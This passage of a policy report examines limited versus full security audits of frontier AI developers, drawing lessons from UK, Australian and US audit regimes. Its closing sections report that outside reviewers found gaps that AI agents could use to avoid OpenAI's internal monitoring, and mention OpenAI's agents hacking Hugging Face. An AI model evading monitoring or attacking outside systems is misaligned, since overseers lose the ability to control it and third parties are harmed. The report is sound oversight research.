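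A developer's public security plans can leave unclear whether outsiders will check its work. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding description of planned safeguards that included two-person approval for access to model weights, a risk process "aligned with" ISO 27001 and regular audits of its cloud environments. A company can describe its own process as aligned with the standard, but certification requires an outside auditor. Anthropic also did not specify whether outsiders or its own staff would conduct the cloud audits.

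A customer with access to a developer's SOC 2 report can check in a few minutes whether it covers more than the product by searching the system description for "training", "research" and "model weights". If these terms don't appear, the report probably covers only the product, and the audit's scope may not match what the customer needs it to cover.

| | Limited audit of the approval rule | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO 27001 | Organisation-wide AI audit |
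|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Did every recorded access have approval? | Did the controls in the described system work throughout the period? | Does the company manage security risks properly within its chosen scope? | Are the company's safety and security claims true, and are its practices good enough? |
| Access | One set of records, the approval software and a few engineers | Records and staff of the described system | Policies, risk assessments, interviews and samples of practice | Extensive documents and interviews at AAL-2; any system or decision at AAL-3 |
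| Time | Days or weeks | Often 3 to 12 months of operation | Three-year certificate with yearly checks | Months at AAL-2; years at AAL-3 |
| Cost | No public figure for AI developers | No public figure for AI developers | No public figure for AI developers | $1 million or more at AAL-2; several million a year at AAL-3 |
| Typical blind spot | Access by another route | Systems outside the description, such as research clusters | Weak controls inside a well-run process | Unsampled areas at AAL-2; sophisticated deception at AAL-3 |

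SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are still useful to a reader who knows what they cover. Both give an outsider some reason to believe that a company's logins, backups and incident process work, which a limited audit of the approval rule does not. But readers may mistakenly take "full" to mean that the audit covered everything the company has.

### A full audit first, then smaller ones

A buyer can use both full-scope and limited audits over time. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies, has long combined the two. In its traditional process, an independent assessor first tests every control required for the service's level of risk, typically more than 300 from NIST's catalogue. Each year after that, an assessor tests a fixed set of core controls, any controls affected by major changes or earlier problems, and a share of the rest, so that every control is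 tested at least once every three years. A newer route, FedRAMP 20x, relies more on automated evidence.

Suppose an AI developer has 300 controls and treats 60 as core. The auditor tests all 300 in the first year. In each later year, she tests the 60 core controls and a third of the other 240. That is 140 tests, less than half as many as in the first year. She tests core controls such as the egress limit and the approval rule every year, and others, such as visitors' badges, every third year.

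A weakness of rotation is the long gap between tests. If a rotating control breaks the day after its test, nobody outside the company may notice for almost three years, which is several generations of models. The developer may also know which third of the controls will be tested next and get those in order beforehand. The auditor can make this harder by choosing each year's share herself and revealing it late, provided she still tests every control within the three years.

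Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar mix but divide the work by how fast things change. They would have auditors examine matters that change slowly, such as governance, in periodic deep assessments, carry out extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change overnight. An AI developer probably needs both approaches, because FedRAMP's core list ensures that the most important controls are tested every year, and monitoring for changes catches some failures in the other controls before those controls are due for testing.

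### Why a limited audit says more after a full one

The order of full and limited audits matters because a limited audit depends on knowing where all the weights are, which routes lead to them and which controls are key. It can't establish these facts without a lot of work. After a full audit, an outsider has already checked them, so a later auditor can spend her time finding out what has changed.

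The earlier example of a developer with six independent routes to its weights shows how large the difference can be. An auditor who confirmed a 1% chance of failure for each of two routes could conclude only that the total risk was between 2% and 76%.

Now suppose that a full audit in January confirmed a 1% chance for each of the six routes, or about 6% in total. By July, the developer has moved its backups and changed its cloud provider, so an auditor retests those two routes and again finds 1% for each. If nothing has changed on the other four, the total is still about 6%. She has done the same work as the auditor in the earlier example, but her reader knows far more because the January audit covered the other four routes.

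This depends on the change records, which may miss things. Suppose each of the four routes that she didn't retest has a 10% chance of having deteriorated, unnoticed, from a 1% to a 30% chance of failure. The average chance for such a route is then 3.9%, and the total for all six is

1 − 0.99² × 0.961⁴,

or about 16%. That is still much better than not knowing whether it is 2% or 76%, but it is nearly three times the January figure. As the full audit ages, a limited audit that builds on it is worth less. A new data centre or a merger could make the old map nearly useless within a week.

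A full audit also gives the next auditor a complete inventory of controls to sample at random, and it makes a bad result easier to interpret. If the approval rule fails in July, a reader of the January report can see which other controls still protect the weights from theft.

### What developers have promised

Most outside scrutiny of AI developers still depends on commitments the developers wrote themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, provides for a roughly yearly outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures. That review is also a limited audit, but it has to cover procedures such as publishing risk reports on time, so a report on approvals for weight access wouldn't satisfy the commitment.

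The same policy provides for outside experts to review the risk reports. Review is mandatory when a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The reviewers receive the report with only legally required redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They consider whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether the redactions were justified.

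A limited security audit wouldn't satisfy this commitment either, but it could fill a gap in it. A reviewer who reads that two people must approve access to the weights can judge whether the argument built on that claim makes sense, but the policy doesn't require her to check the access records to see whether the claim is true. The policy also calls for reviewers with experience in testing for dangerous capabilities, but doesn't mention experience in auditing security. An auditor's report on the controls that matter most to the argument would give reviewers firmer evidence.

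Other developers have mostly promised less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%, and seven companies scored zero for involving internal audit. The study scored documents, so a company with good practices but a sparse framework would score poorly. It also recorded OpenAI's promise of outside validation for its security controls. A limited audit comes closer to satisfying that promise than the others, depending on how many controls "validation" has to cover.

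The study also found that many commitments use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which make it hard to determine whether a company kept them. For example, a promise to protect weights appropriately gives an auditor little to check. This also matters legally, because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, and the study notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

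### What laws, codes and the White House accord require

In early July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way, after California and New York, and the first to make them hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from developers' own documents to independent verification.

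LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the act as requiring large developers to publish and implement a framework that covers cybersecurity and internal governance, among other subjects. The act also sets rules for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audit requirement begins only on 1 January 2028.

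A limited audit of the approval rule would almost certainly not satisfy SB 315, because the auditor has to examine compliance across all these subjects, but it could serve as evidence for the part on cybersecurity. How deeply an Illinois auditor examines security may depend on the developer's own framework. An auditor can test a promise of two-person approval for every access to the weights, but if the framework promises "industry-leading protections", she may be able to confirm little more than that a security team exists. The law could therefore reward vague frameworks unless the state or the auditors insist on precise ones.

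California has set up institutions for AI audits but does not require any audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 813* (2026), noted that several bills had proposed independent audits of AI but none had become law in the state. Two related bills became law on 9 September, but neither requires audits.

The first, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. A state agency must set up a register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without being on it (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A registered auditor's report must include a signed statement that she followed the law. She may not have interests that would impair her independence, or seek a job with the company while she is auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would have barred her from taking a job there for twelve months after the audit, which would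 have better protected against auditors going easy on a future employer.

The second, SB 813, sets up a voluntary scheme. According to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, the state will establish "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems and models, and convene working groups to help identify safety standards. The version the Assembly committee analysed in July distinguished minimum standards, which reflect legal requirements, from advanced ones that go well beyond them. That version concentrated on AI systems and models, so a test of who can open a file at the company's data centre may not fit the scheme well.

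Neither Californian law requires a developer to have an audit, so a limited audit does not fulfil a legal duty under either. Audits may matter more later. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit" and expected other states to follow.

A developer can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories state which attackers they intend to defend against, including insiders, and adopt measures to match, such as protections for unreleased weights. They should also get assurance that the measures work, for example through outside reviews or simulated attacks. A limited audit could supply part of that assurance, but it could not show that the developer meets its security goal, because the goal covers every kind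 of attacker the developer named and the approval rule stops only some of them.

The weakest of these documents is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The terms, as reported, do not set the scope of the auditor's examination, so a developer could probably meet them with a limited audit. Because the accord is voluntary, a developer that had no audit at all would break its promise without breaking the law.

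### Whether to start narrow

These laws therefore won't require most developers to undergo a broad outside audit before 2028 at the earliest. In the meantime, developers could have limited audits done or prepare for full ones.

One reason to start with limited audits is that they are faster and need less scarce expertise. A firm can test the approval rule this quarter, while an AAL-2 audit takes months and needs people who understand models, security and corporate governance. A better reason is that auditors can examine each control in more depth. A team with 200 working days can spend ten days on each of 20 controls or two days on each of 100. Two days might be enough to check visitors' badges, but not to test an egress limit properly, because the auditor has to look for other connections, set off the alarm, time the response and read the change history.

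Limited audits also let people learn by doing. The Assembly committee quotes Anthropic's 2024 argument that nobody yet knew which standards AI systems should meet, and that the way to find out was to build a prototype testing regime. Limited audits are cheap prototypes. If an auditor's criteria for the approval rule are bad, she can rewrite them in a week, whereas a mistake in a standard with 300 controls might take years to correct. Even Brundage and colleagues, who make the strongest case for examining whole companies, recommend starting with AAL-1, where the auditor typically examines one system.

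The argument against narrow audits is that they may displace fuller ones. A developer that can put "independently audited" on its website has less reason to pay for a second, more uncomfortable examination, and its customers may stop asking for one. Auditing firms will train staff for the work they can sell, and legislators may write the existing practice into law because it already exists and companies have accepted it. Each step seems plausible, and together they could leave the industry with almost no evidence about anything except approvals, for which the evidence would be excellent.

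How serious this is depends on what would have happened without the limited audit. If a developer has never given an outside auditor access to its weights, a limited audit doesn't displace a fuller one. The danger is greater when a customer or a government is about to demand a full audit and the developer offers a limited one instead. A regulator should be particularly wary of a developer that suddenly becomes enthusiastic about limited audits in late 2027.

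On balance, the FedRAMP order is better for a developer that can afford it, since the first full audit makes all the later limited ones more informative. A developer that can't yet afford it, or can't find the auditors, could begin with a broad but shallow survey. In a few weeks, an outsider could list every place that holds weights, all connections out of those places and all suppliers with access, without testing any controls. She could then choose two or three choke points and test them thoroughly. The survey won't show whether the remaining controls work, but it reduces much of the abstraction error because readers can see how much of the company the tests left out.

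Before the first limited audit begins, the developer should also commit publicly to a date for the full audit. For large developers subject to the Illinois law, 2028 is a natural choice because mandatory audits begin that year. Limited audits in 2027 would then let developers find and fix problems before the full audit. For example, a developer that discovers in March 2027 that its access log omits a maintenance tool would have nine months to fix the log before 2028.

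## What limited audits have shown in other sectors

Giving a developer nine months to fix its access log helps only if the developer fixes it and a better log makes theft less likely. Other sectors have audited short lists of controls for years and offer some evidence on both points. Three especially useful cases are a British certificate for five basic controls, Australian audits of government bodies, and American audits of pension plans that left out the investments.

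### Five basic controls in the UK

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme, launched in 2014, that certifies five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration of computers, control over user accounts, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, a company fills in a questionnaire, someone at board level signs it, and an outside assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the company's systems. Companies must renew either certificate every year. The UK government counted 38,591 basic certificates and 12,477 Plus certificates in the year to 30 June 2025.

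There is good evidence that the five controls would work if companies carried them out. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, cites two technical studies by Such and colleagues. In the first, from 2015, the controls mitigated 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. In the second, from 2019, which covered 137 vulnerabilities across 20 small and medium-sized companies, the controls fully mitigated 69%, partly mitigated 29% and did nothing about 1.5%. Both studies are mainly about design effectiveness, so they can't show how many certified companies keep their software up to date.

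Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 organisations that held or had once held a certificate and 516 that never had, to find out what certification changes. Of the first group, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But the organisations without certificates were about as confident in their own security, which the evaluators attributed to overconfidence. A company's confidence is therefore poor evidence that it is secure, whether or not it has a certificate.

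The survey also asked certificate holders how fully they would have adopted each control if they had never joined the scheme. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2. If those answers are right, certification made little difference to the controls, because the companies that sought it were already careful. The evaluators suspect that some respondents overstated what they would have done, and one interview supports this. A large company said that without the scheme, nobody would have been monitoring the 500 to 600 of its machines that were at the end of their supported life.

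The survey can't show how much of the difference between the two groups comes from the scheme. The evaluators relied on certification firms to pass on the questionnaire, and some may not have. Only 6% of the uncertified organisations they telephoned took part, and a common reason for refusing was reluctance to discuss security with outsiders. The evaluators also had no time to match certified companies with similar uncertified ones. They considered measuring the same companies before and after certification, which would have been more informative, but it would have taken at least a year.

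### What fewer insurance claims prove

Insurance claims are better evidence than opinions. Pye Tait Consulting cites a National Cyber Security Centre figure that organisations certified under Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same insurance policy. The figure later rose to 92%. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, an anniversary speech by the cybersecurity minister, cites it as proof that the scheme improves security.

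A lower rate of insurance claims among certified companies doesn't prove that certification prevents claims, because careful companies may be more likely to get certified. Suppose that certification has no effect, that careful companies have a 1% chance of making a claim each year, and that careless ones have a 10% chance. If 95% of certified companies are careful but only 25% of uncertified ones are, certified companies will make claims at a rate of 1.45%, which is 81% lower than the 7.75% rate among uncertified companies.

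However, it is harder to explain the whole 92% this way. Even if every certified company were careful and every uncertified one careless, these rates would produce only a 90% difference. For selection alone to produce 92%, careless companies would have to claim at least 12.5 times as often as careful ones. Many companies also join for reasons other than caution. In the survey, 35% said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. So the scheme probably prevents some attacks, but the published figures don't show how many.

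IASME, which runs the Cyber Essentials scheme, quotes the wealth manager St James's Place in its *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*. St James's Place requires Cyber Essentials Plus across its network of partner firms and reports about 80% fewer security incidents. Because the partners had to be certified, the fall can't be explained by more cautious firms choosing certification. But there was no comparison group, and incidents might have fallen anyway, for example because the company changed its email system in the same year.

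None of these figures separates the basic certificate from the Plus version, so they don't show whether an assessor's tests prevent more claims than a questionnaire does, which is what an AI developer would most want to know before paying for an audit.

Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 53 organisations that had an ISO 27001 certificate but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% of them said they met only some of the five basic controls. An organisation can evidently hold a broad certificate and still have gaps in the basics. This applies to AI developers too, so it is worth spending a day checking whether a developer's laptops have the latest security updates, whatever certificates it holds.

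The insurance figures carry over much less well, because most of the attackers involved were probably looking for any easy victim. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* overview claims protection against "almost all cyber threats", but according to the evaluation, the scheme does not address advanced, targeted attacks. Someone who wants the weights of a particular model can't switch to an easier victim, so they have to keep trying the same developer and will look for a route that the five controls don't cover.

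There are also too few frontier developers for this kind of statistic. If there were ten, each with a 2% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of no theft in three years would be about 55%. An audit scheme that halved the risk would raise that to about 74%. Three years without a theft would be very weak evidence of whether the scheme worked, especially since an unnoticed theft would look the same as no theft.

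### Australian government bodies that rated themselves

Since 2013, the Australian government has required its departments and agencies to implement four controls, known as the Top Four. They must allow only approved software to run, patch applications, patch operating systems, and restrict administrator privileges. Each body rates its own compliance every year. The Australian National Audit Office, which reports to parliament, has repeatedly checked these ratings, so the Australian case, unlike the British one, can show how often organisations are wrong about their own controls.

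The Australian National Audit Office's *Cyber Security Strategies of Non-Corporate Commonwealth Entities* (2021) examined seven bodies in detail. None had fully implemented all four controls. Three had claimed to have fully implemented at least one, and two of them were wrong about one control. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had not properly restricted administrator privileges. The Attorney-General's Department had not fully patched its operating systems, although it ran the security framework and collected other entities' ratings. The third body, which manages a government investment fund, had rated its two controls correctly.

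Other audits had mixed results. The Australian National Audit Office had checked three bodies a few years earlier in *Cyber Resilience*. iTnews reported on two larger reviews in *Fed govt cyber resilience unchanged since last year* and *Cyber basics still beyond fed gov as Essential Eight mandate looms*.

| Year of audit | Bodies whose ratings were checked | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
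| 2017–18 | 3 | Two had reported their compliance accurately |
| 2019–20 | 18 | One had reached the required level; some others had wrongly claimed to |
| 2020–21 | 3 that claimed at least one full control | One was right about all its claims |
| 2021–22 | 19 | Two claimed the required level, and both had evidence for it |

These numbers are too small to give a reliable error rate, and the auditors did not choose the bodies at random. For the 2021 audit, they wanted a spread of high and low ratings. But the errors are common enough that an outsider shouldn't accept a rating without evidence, even from an organisation with no obvious wish to deceive.

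Some of the errors probably came from the rating scheme. The Australian National Audit Office warned that shortcomings in the government's model for measuring progress could lead bodies to overstate their compliance by accident. Under the rules in force by 2021, a body received a suggested level based on its answers to an online form, but could choose a higher one if it gave a reason. An AI developer that rates itself against RAND's security levels has even more room for error, because RAND did not intend its lists of measures as a compliance standard.

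Comparing self-ratings with audit results is also easy to get wrong. iTnews' *Fed agencies cop mass fail in core systems cyber review* reports that auditors placed 76% of controls at the two lowest levels, while 73% of agencies had rated themselves below the baseline. The auditors described these results as in line with each other, but the article takes them as a sign that security was worse than agencies admitted. The first figure is a share of controls and the second is a share of agencies, so comparing them doesn't support that conclusion.

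Years of audits did not bring most of the audited Australian government bodies up to standard. Over five audits between 2014 and 2019, the Australian National Audit Office found only six of 17 bodies compliant with the Top Four cybersecurity strategies, and it concluded that the regulatory framework had not driven enough improvement. Auditors can report to parliament that a department hasn't patched its servers, but someone still has to make the department patch them.

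### The Australian parliament's network

In 2019, a state-sponsored attacker broke into the Australian parliament's network. The department that runs the network told an inquiry that it had all of the Top Four controls in place at the time, according to iTnews' *Parliament's 'unique' IT needs blamed for ASD Essential Eight shortfall*. If so, a limited audit of those controls could have given the department a perfect result shortly before the attack.

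It may not have been true. IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight* describes a 2026 audit of the same department, which found limited evidence for its earlier self-assessments, though it is unclear whether those include the ones from 2019. By 2026, the government required eight controls instead of four, and the department fell short on seven. Its inventories of important systems and information were out of date, and a working group meant to coordinate security had not met during the 12 months the auditors examined. The department relied on other measures to make up for missing controls, but these did not cover all its systems.

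The 2026 audit supports checking inventories before testing controls, since a department without a complete list of its systems can't know whether it has patched them all. The Australian National Audit Office's *Management of cyber security in the Department of Parliamentary Services* lists three questions for the audit: whether the department had assessed its risks, whether it had implemented the right controls, and whether it had good grounds for confidence in its cyber security. A limited audit of an AI developer could usefully include the third question, because the developer's own checks will have to catch failures between audits.

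The Australian auditors also found a reasonable way to publish their results. Australia's signals intelligence agency had warned them that attackers use public information about weaknesses to choose targets, so in 2021 they left much of the technical detail out of the public report and gave it to the bodies concerned. Parliament could still see which departments had made false claims, and about which control. A public report on an AI developer could include the same kind of information without helping a thief much.

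But the Australian auditors have advantages that an AI developer's auditor usually lacks. They work under an act of parliament, choose which bodies to examine, and publish their results even when they are embarrassing. Their list of controls also changes slowly, with the government requiring the same four from 2013 until July 2022, when it moved to eight. An AI developer might replace its entire training cluster several times in nine years, so a list that suited the first cluster could miss the main routes into the last one. An audit of an AI developer may also come too late, because patching a server doesn't undo a theft that has already happened.

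### Pension audits that left out the investments

The American case is the closest to what accountants call a limited-scope audit. A 1974 law, ERISA, requires most large employee benefit plans, including pension plans, to have an independent accountant audit their accounts every year. The law lets a plan's management exclude investment information from the audit if a regulated bank, insurer or similar institution certifies it as complete and accurate. The accountant still tests other matters, such as whether the employer paid the right contributions and retired members received the right benefits.

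Investments make up nearly all of the assets of many pension plans. Accountants who left investments out of the audit therefore used to issue a disclaimer, stating that they gave no opinion on the accounts as a whole. A plan could pay for an audit every year without ever getting an opinion on whether its accounts were right.

The Labor Department's inspector general spent decades asking Congress to abolish this exemption, arguing that such audits gave plan members little or no assurance. A main criticism was that a bank's certificate may confirm only what is in the bank's own records. If a plan owns shares in a private company that nobody trades, the bank may just pass on the value the fund manager gave it. The bank, the plan and the accountant could all comply with the law without anyone checking whether the shares were worth that much.

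The department also found serious problems in the work that accountants did carry out. *Assessing the Quality of Employee Benefit Plan Audits* (2015) reviewed 400 audits from the 2011 filing year and found major deficiencies in 39% of them. The plans with deficient audits held $653 billion and had 22.5 million members. Those members couldn't rely on the audits, but the finding doesn't mean that the $653 billion was lost.

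More experienced firms did much better. Major deficiencies appeared in 76% of audits by the firms that audited the fewest plans, compared with 12% by the firms that audited the most. The sample included both full and limited audits, so the 39% can't be attributed to the exemption. It does show that a narrow scope doesn't guarantee careful work, and that an accountant who audits one benefit plan a year may not know what to look for.

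Congress kept the exemption, but in 2019 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants issued a new auditing standard, SAS 136, which changed the audit's name. The standard replaced "limited-scope audit" with "ERISA Section 103(a)(3)(C) audit", after the paragraph of the law that allows it. The new name is more precise but probably won't help most pension plan members.

The accountant now gives an opinion on whether the information outside the certificate is fairly presented, and on whether the investment figures in the accounts agree with the certified ones. Management has to determine that the institution is entitled to certify the information, and the accountant has to ask how management reached that conclusion. The accountant still doesn't test the certified figures.

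The two-part opinion states more clearly what the accountant did and gives her less excuse for neglecting the parts she is responsible for. But a hurried reader may see the word "opinion" and assume that somebody audited the investments, whereas the old disclaimer gave a warning. The Labor Department repeated its study and reported in 2023 that 30% of audits had major deficiencies. Those audits were for the 2020 plan year, before the new standard became mandatory, so the improvement can't be due to the standard.

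Someone auditing an AI developer is in a similar position when she relies on a cloud company's own security report. She should at least check that the report covers the right data centres and months, and state plainly that she did not test anything in it.

The comparison with pensions understates the danger in one respect, because a thief can adapt to what auditors examine and the value of a share can't. A thief who learns that auditors never examine the cloud provider's administrators has a good reason to bribe an administrator.

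### Checklists, assessors and enforcement in US security rules

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, covers a wider range of cases. It compares what it counts as seven US security regimes, in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards, to see what AI developers and governments could learn from them. The researchers warn that too little security data is public to show which regimes work best. Their lessons are therefore more useful as a list of things that have gone wrong than as a ranking.

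Precise rules are easier to follow and to enforce. A security manager told the researchers that the rules for contractors with classified information were easier to understand because they were detailed. The drawback, according to a security expert they interviewed, is that companies may treat compliance as a box-ticking exercise and assume that it makes them secure. The payment card industry partly solves this by letting a company replace a specified control with a different one if it can show that the replacement achieves the same objective. An AI developer could use the same arrangement for its approval rule, provided that an auditor, not the developer, decides whether the alternative is as good.

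Detailed rules also go out of date. A review of the chemical industry's regime found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade, and that some companies thought the guidance no longer applied to them. A fixed checklist for frontier developers would probably go out of date much sooner.

A good rule does little if the assessor can't detect violations. Companies that handle payment cards need regular scans of their networks for known weaknesses. Researchers who tested the scanning tools found that some missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious unresolved problems could still get certified. Anyone buying an audit can guard against this by testing the auditor. For example, a developer could leave a harmless decoy file on a server outside the approval system and see whether the auditor finds it.

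Assessors also have to want to find problems. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes but did not measure how well any of them worked. They concluded from the wider literature on auditing that firms chosen by the company they audit have a reason to be lenient, because they want to be hired again. They still thought that private firms could carry out security audits of AI developers more efficiently than a government agency, as long as a public body supervised them.

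The most direct warning about limited scope comes from health care. Mitch and colleagues report that in 2024 the US health department's inspector general found the department's audits too narrow to assess how well organisations protected electronic health records, or to reduce risks across the sector. The regime also had a serious shortage of resources. It covers more than a million organisations, but at one point it had only 60 investigators, or about one for every 17,000. AI regulators would have an easier job in this respect, because there are few enough frontier developers to visit them all.

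Self-certification did badly wherever the study examined it. When the health department began checking organisations instead of waiting for complaints, it found widespread non-compliance. The Defense Department let contractors certify their own security until a 2019 audit found that some lacked basic measures such as a second login factor. It now requires outside assessments for many of them. These results fit the Australian ones and suggest that a first audit of even a few controls is likely to find problems.

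After an audit finds problems, someone still has to make sure they are fixed. The electricity industry's standards were voluntary for years, and some companies didn't fully follow them. In 2005, Congress gave the industry's standards body the power to penalise companies that broke them. Such powers can also lapse. The law behind the chemical regime expired in 2023, and the government could no longer enforce the rules.

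Mitch and colleagues found that regulators with the power to punish use it sparingly. These regulators generally let a company draw up a plan and correct the fault by an agreed date, and reserve penalties for serious, repeated or wilful violations. The same approach makes sense for most of what auditors find at an AI developer, such as a missing policy document or a late review of the approvers' list. Allowing time for a plan would be a mistake if auditors found an unguarded copy of the weights. The developer should take that copy offline the same day, and the parties should agree before the audit starts on who can order the developer to do so.

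## What outside security reviews of AI developers have shown

Outsiders who have closely examined AI developers' defences have usually found flaws, but the public rarely learns whether anyone checked the fixes. Few of these reviews have been published, and most of those cover a single product or monitoring system. The developer usually had some say over what the reviewers could publish.

### Anthropic's design audits

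In May 2025, Anthropic reported that third parties had audited the initial design of its ASL-3 controls, the stricter protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4. It said the auditors made important suggestions for improving the design. In that account, Anthropic does not name the auditors, say when they did the work, list the controls they examined or describe their suggestions.

The auditors probably did some real work, since a company has no obvious reason to falsely report that its first design needed important changes. Anthropic also has a process for investigating and fixing audit findings, though it did not confirm that it had adopted each suggestion. But a design audit can't show whether people followed the approval rule once it was in force.

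The same report lists other outside checks that do cover how controls operate. Anthropic had a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate, and it regularly hired testers to attack its systems. However, an outsider can't tell whether the SOC 2 auditor tested any of the 100 or more controls the company had just added, and Anthropic did not publish the results of the simulated attacks. The standard's scope also limits all this work, because it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-sponsored attackers who target Anthropic specifically. Even a perfect audit against the standard would not cover them.

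Anthropic planned to bring in outside auditors more often. Its second risk report, published on 14 August 2026, would have been a natural place to describe their work. The Next Web's article on the report mentions no later audit of the security controls, but it focuses on other subjects. The article says the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of Anthropic's board, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports but had not done so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the trust should at least ask for one next time.

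Anthropic gave a copy of its own model, Claude Mythos 5, access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and produced three criticisms, which Anthropic published and called fair. One was that the company had redacted an entire incident when it could have described it in general terms. No human could have searched that much material in 24 minutes, so this is a useful way to look for omissions. But Anthropic built the reviewer and chose its instructions, so outsiders can't treat the result as an independent audit.

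### OpenAI's internal monitoring

OpenAI uses AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, for much of its internal work. An agent that misbehaves there is a kind of insider threat, and OpenAI has a monitoring system meant to catch it. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, tested this system from inside the company.

The Straits Times reports in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that each evaluator sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany the researchers on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building. These precautions make sense for a developer worried about reviewers taking its secrets to a rival, and they don't seem to have stopped the researchers from finding problems.

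CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that METR found several vulnerabilities that agents could have used to avoid monitoring. It also reports METR's estimate that only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring.

An auditor who started from the monitoring system's records could have found no exceptions even though between 6% and 25% of the traffic was outside the system. The wide range also suggests that two people with access to the code had trouble determining how much traffic there was to monitor.

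METR and Redwood published their summary on 22 October, but it describes OpenAI's monitoring up to 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system while they worked. OpenAI told the researchers that it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that the system had important gaps in July, but they have only OpenAI's statement that it closed them.

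An earlier test at Anthropic had a similar result. METR (2026) reports in its June progress report that one of its researchers spent weeks there testing the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher found weaknesses but judged that they would be very hard for current models to exploit. Two cases are too few to establish how often such systems have gaps, though they fit the experience of other sectors.

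### What readers learn from redaction terms

METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a full 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

METR had negotiated better terms for other work. In August 2026, it reported on how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises for the investigation. Their report, which beSpacific reposted as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), opens with a statement that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has a similar statement. For that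 report, the companies supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally, and METR wrote private reports as well as the public one.

A statement like this changes what a reader can conclude when a report doesn't mention any removed findings. Suppose developers remove an important finding from one review in five. If reviewers are free to tell readers when this happens, a report without such a warning is very probably complete. If they aren't, the reader has to assume a 20% chance that something important is missing, however reassuring the rest looks. The statement gives a thief almost no useful information, so a developer would have trouble refusing it on security grounds.

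The right to approve a whole text is harder to interpret than a right to redact. When METR (2026) evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. A lawyer can have good reasons to check a text for confidential details, but it is less clear why a communications team should approve an independent evaluation. Readers also can't see what, if anything, that team changed.

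METR and Redwood expected later evaluations to be more transparent than the one in July, and some of the agreements OpenAI signed in November do allow reviewers to explain how redactions affected them.

### A government test of ChatGPT Agent

In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested a single product, ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites and a computer on a customer's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped CAISI's team understand how OpenAI had built the product. The team then attacked the released version in July.

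CAISI found two previously unknown security vulnerabilities in an OpenAI product, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day of hearing about them. CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made both vulnerabilities useless to an attacker, but further analysis showed that an attacker could exploit them by combining them with a different kind of weakness. An auditor who tested each protection separately could easily have recorded both vulnerabilities as harmless.

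The test shows that a product on sale to the public had at least two serious flaws, and that OpenAI could repair such flaws quickly. It doesn't show how many other flaws remained. The test covered attacks on the product's users, not theft of the model.

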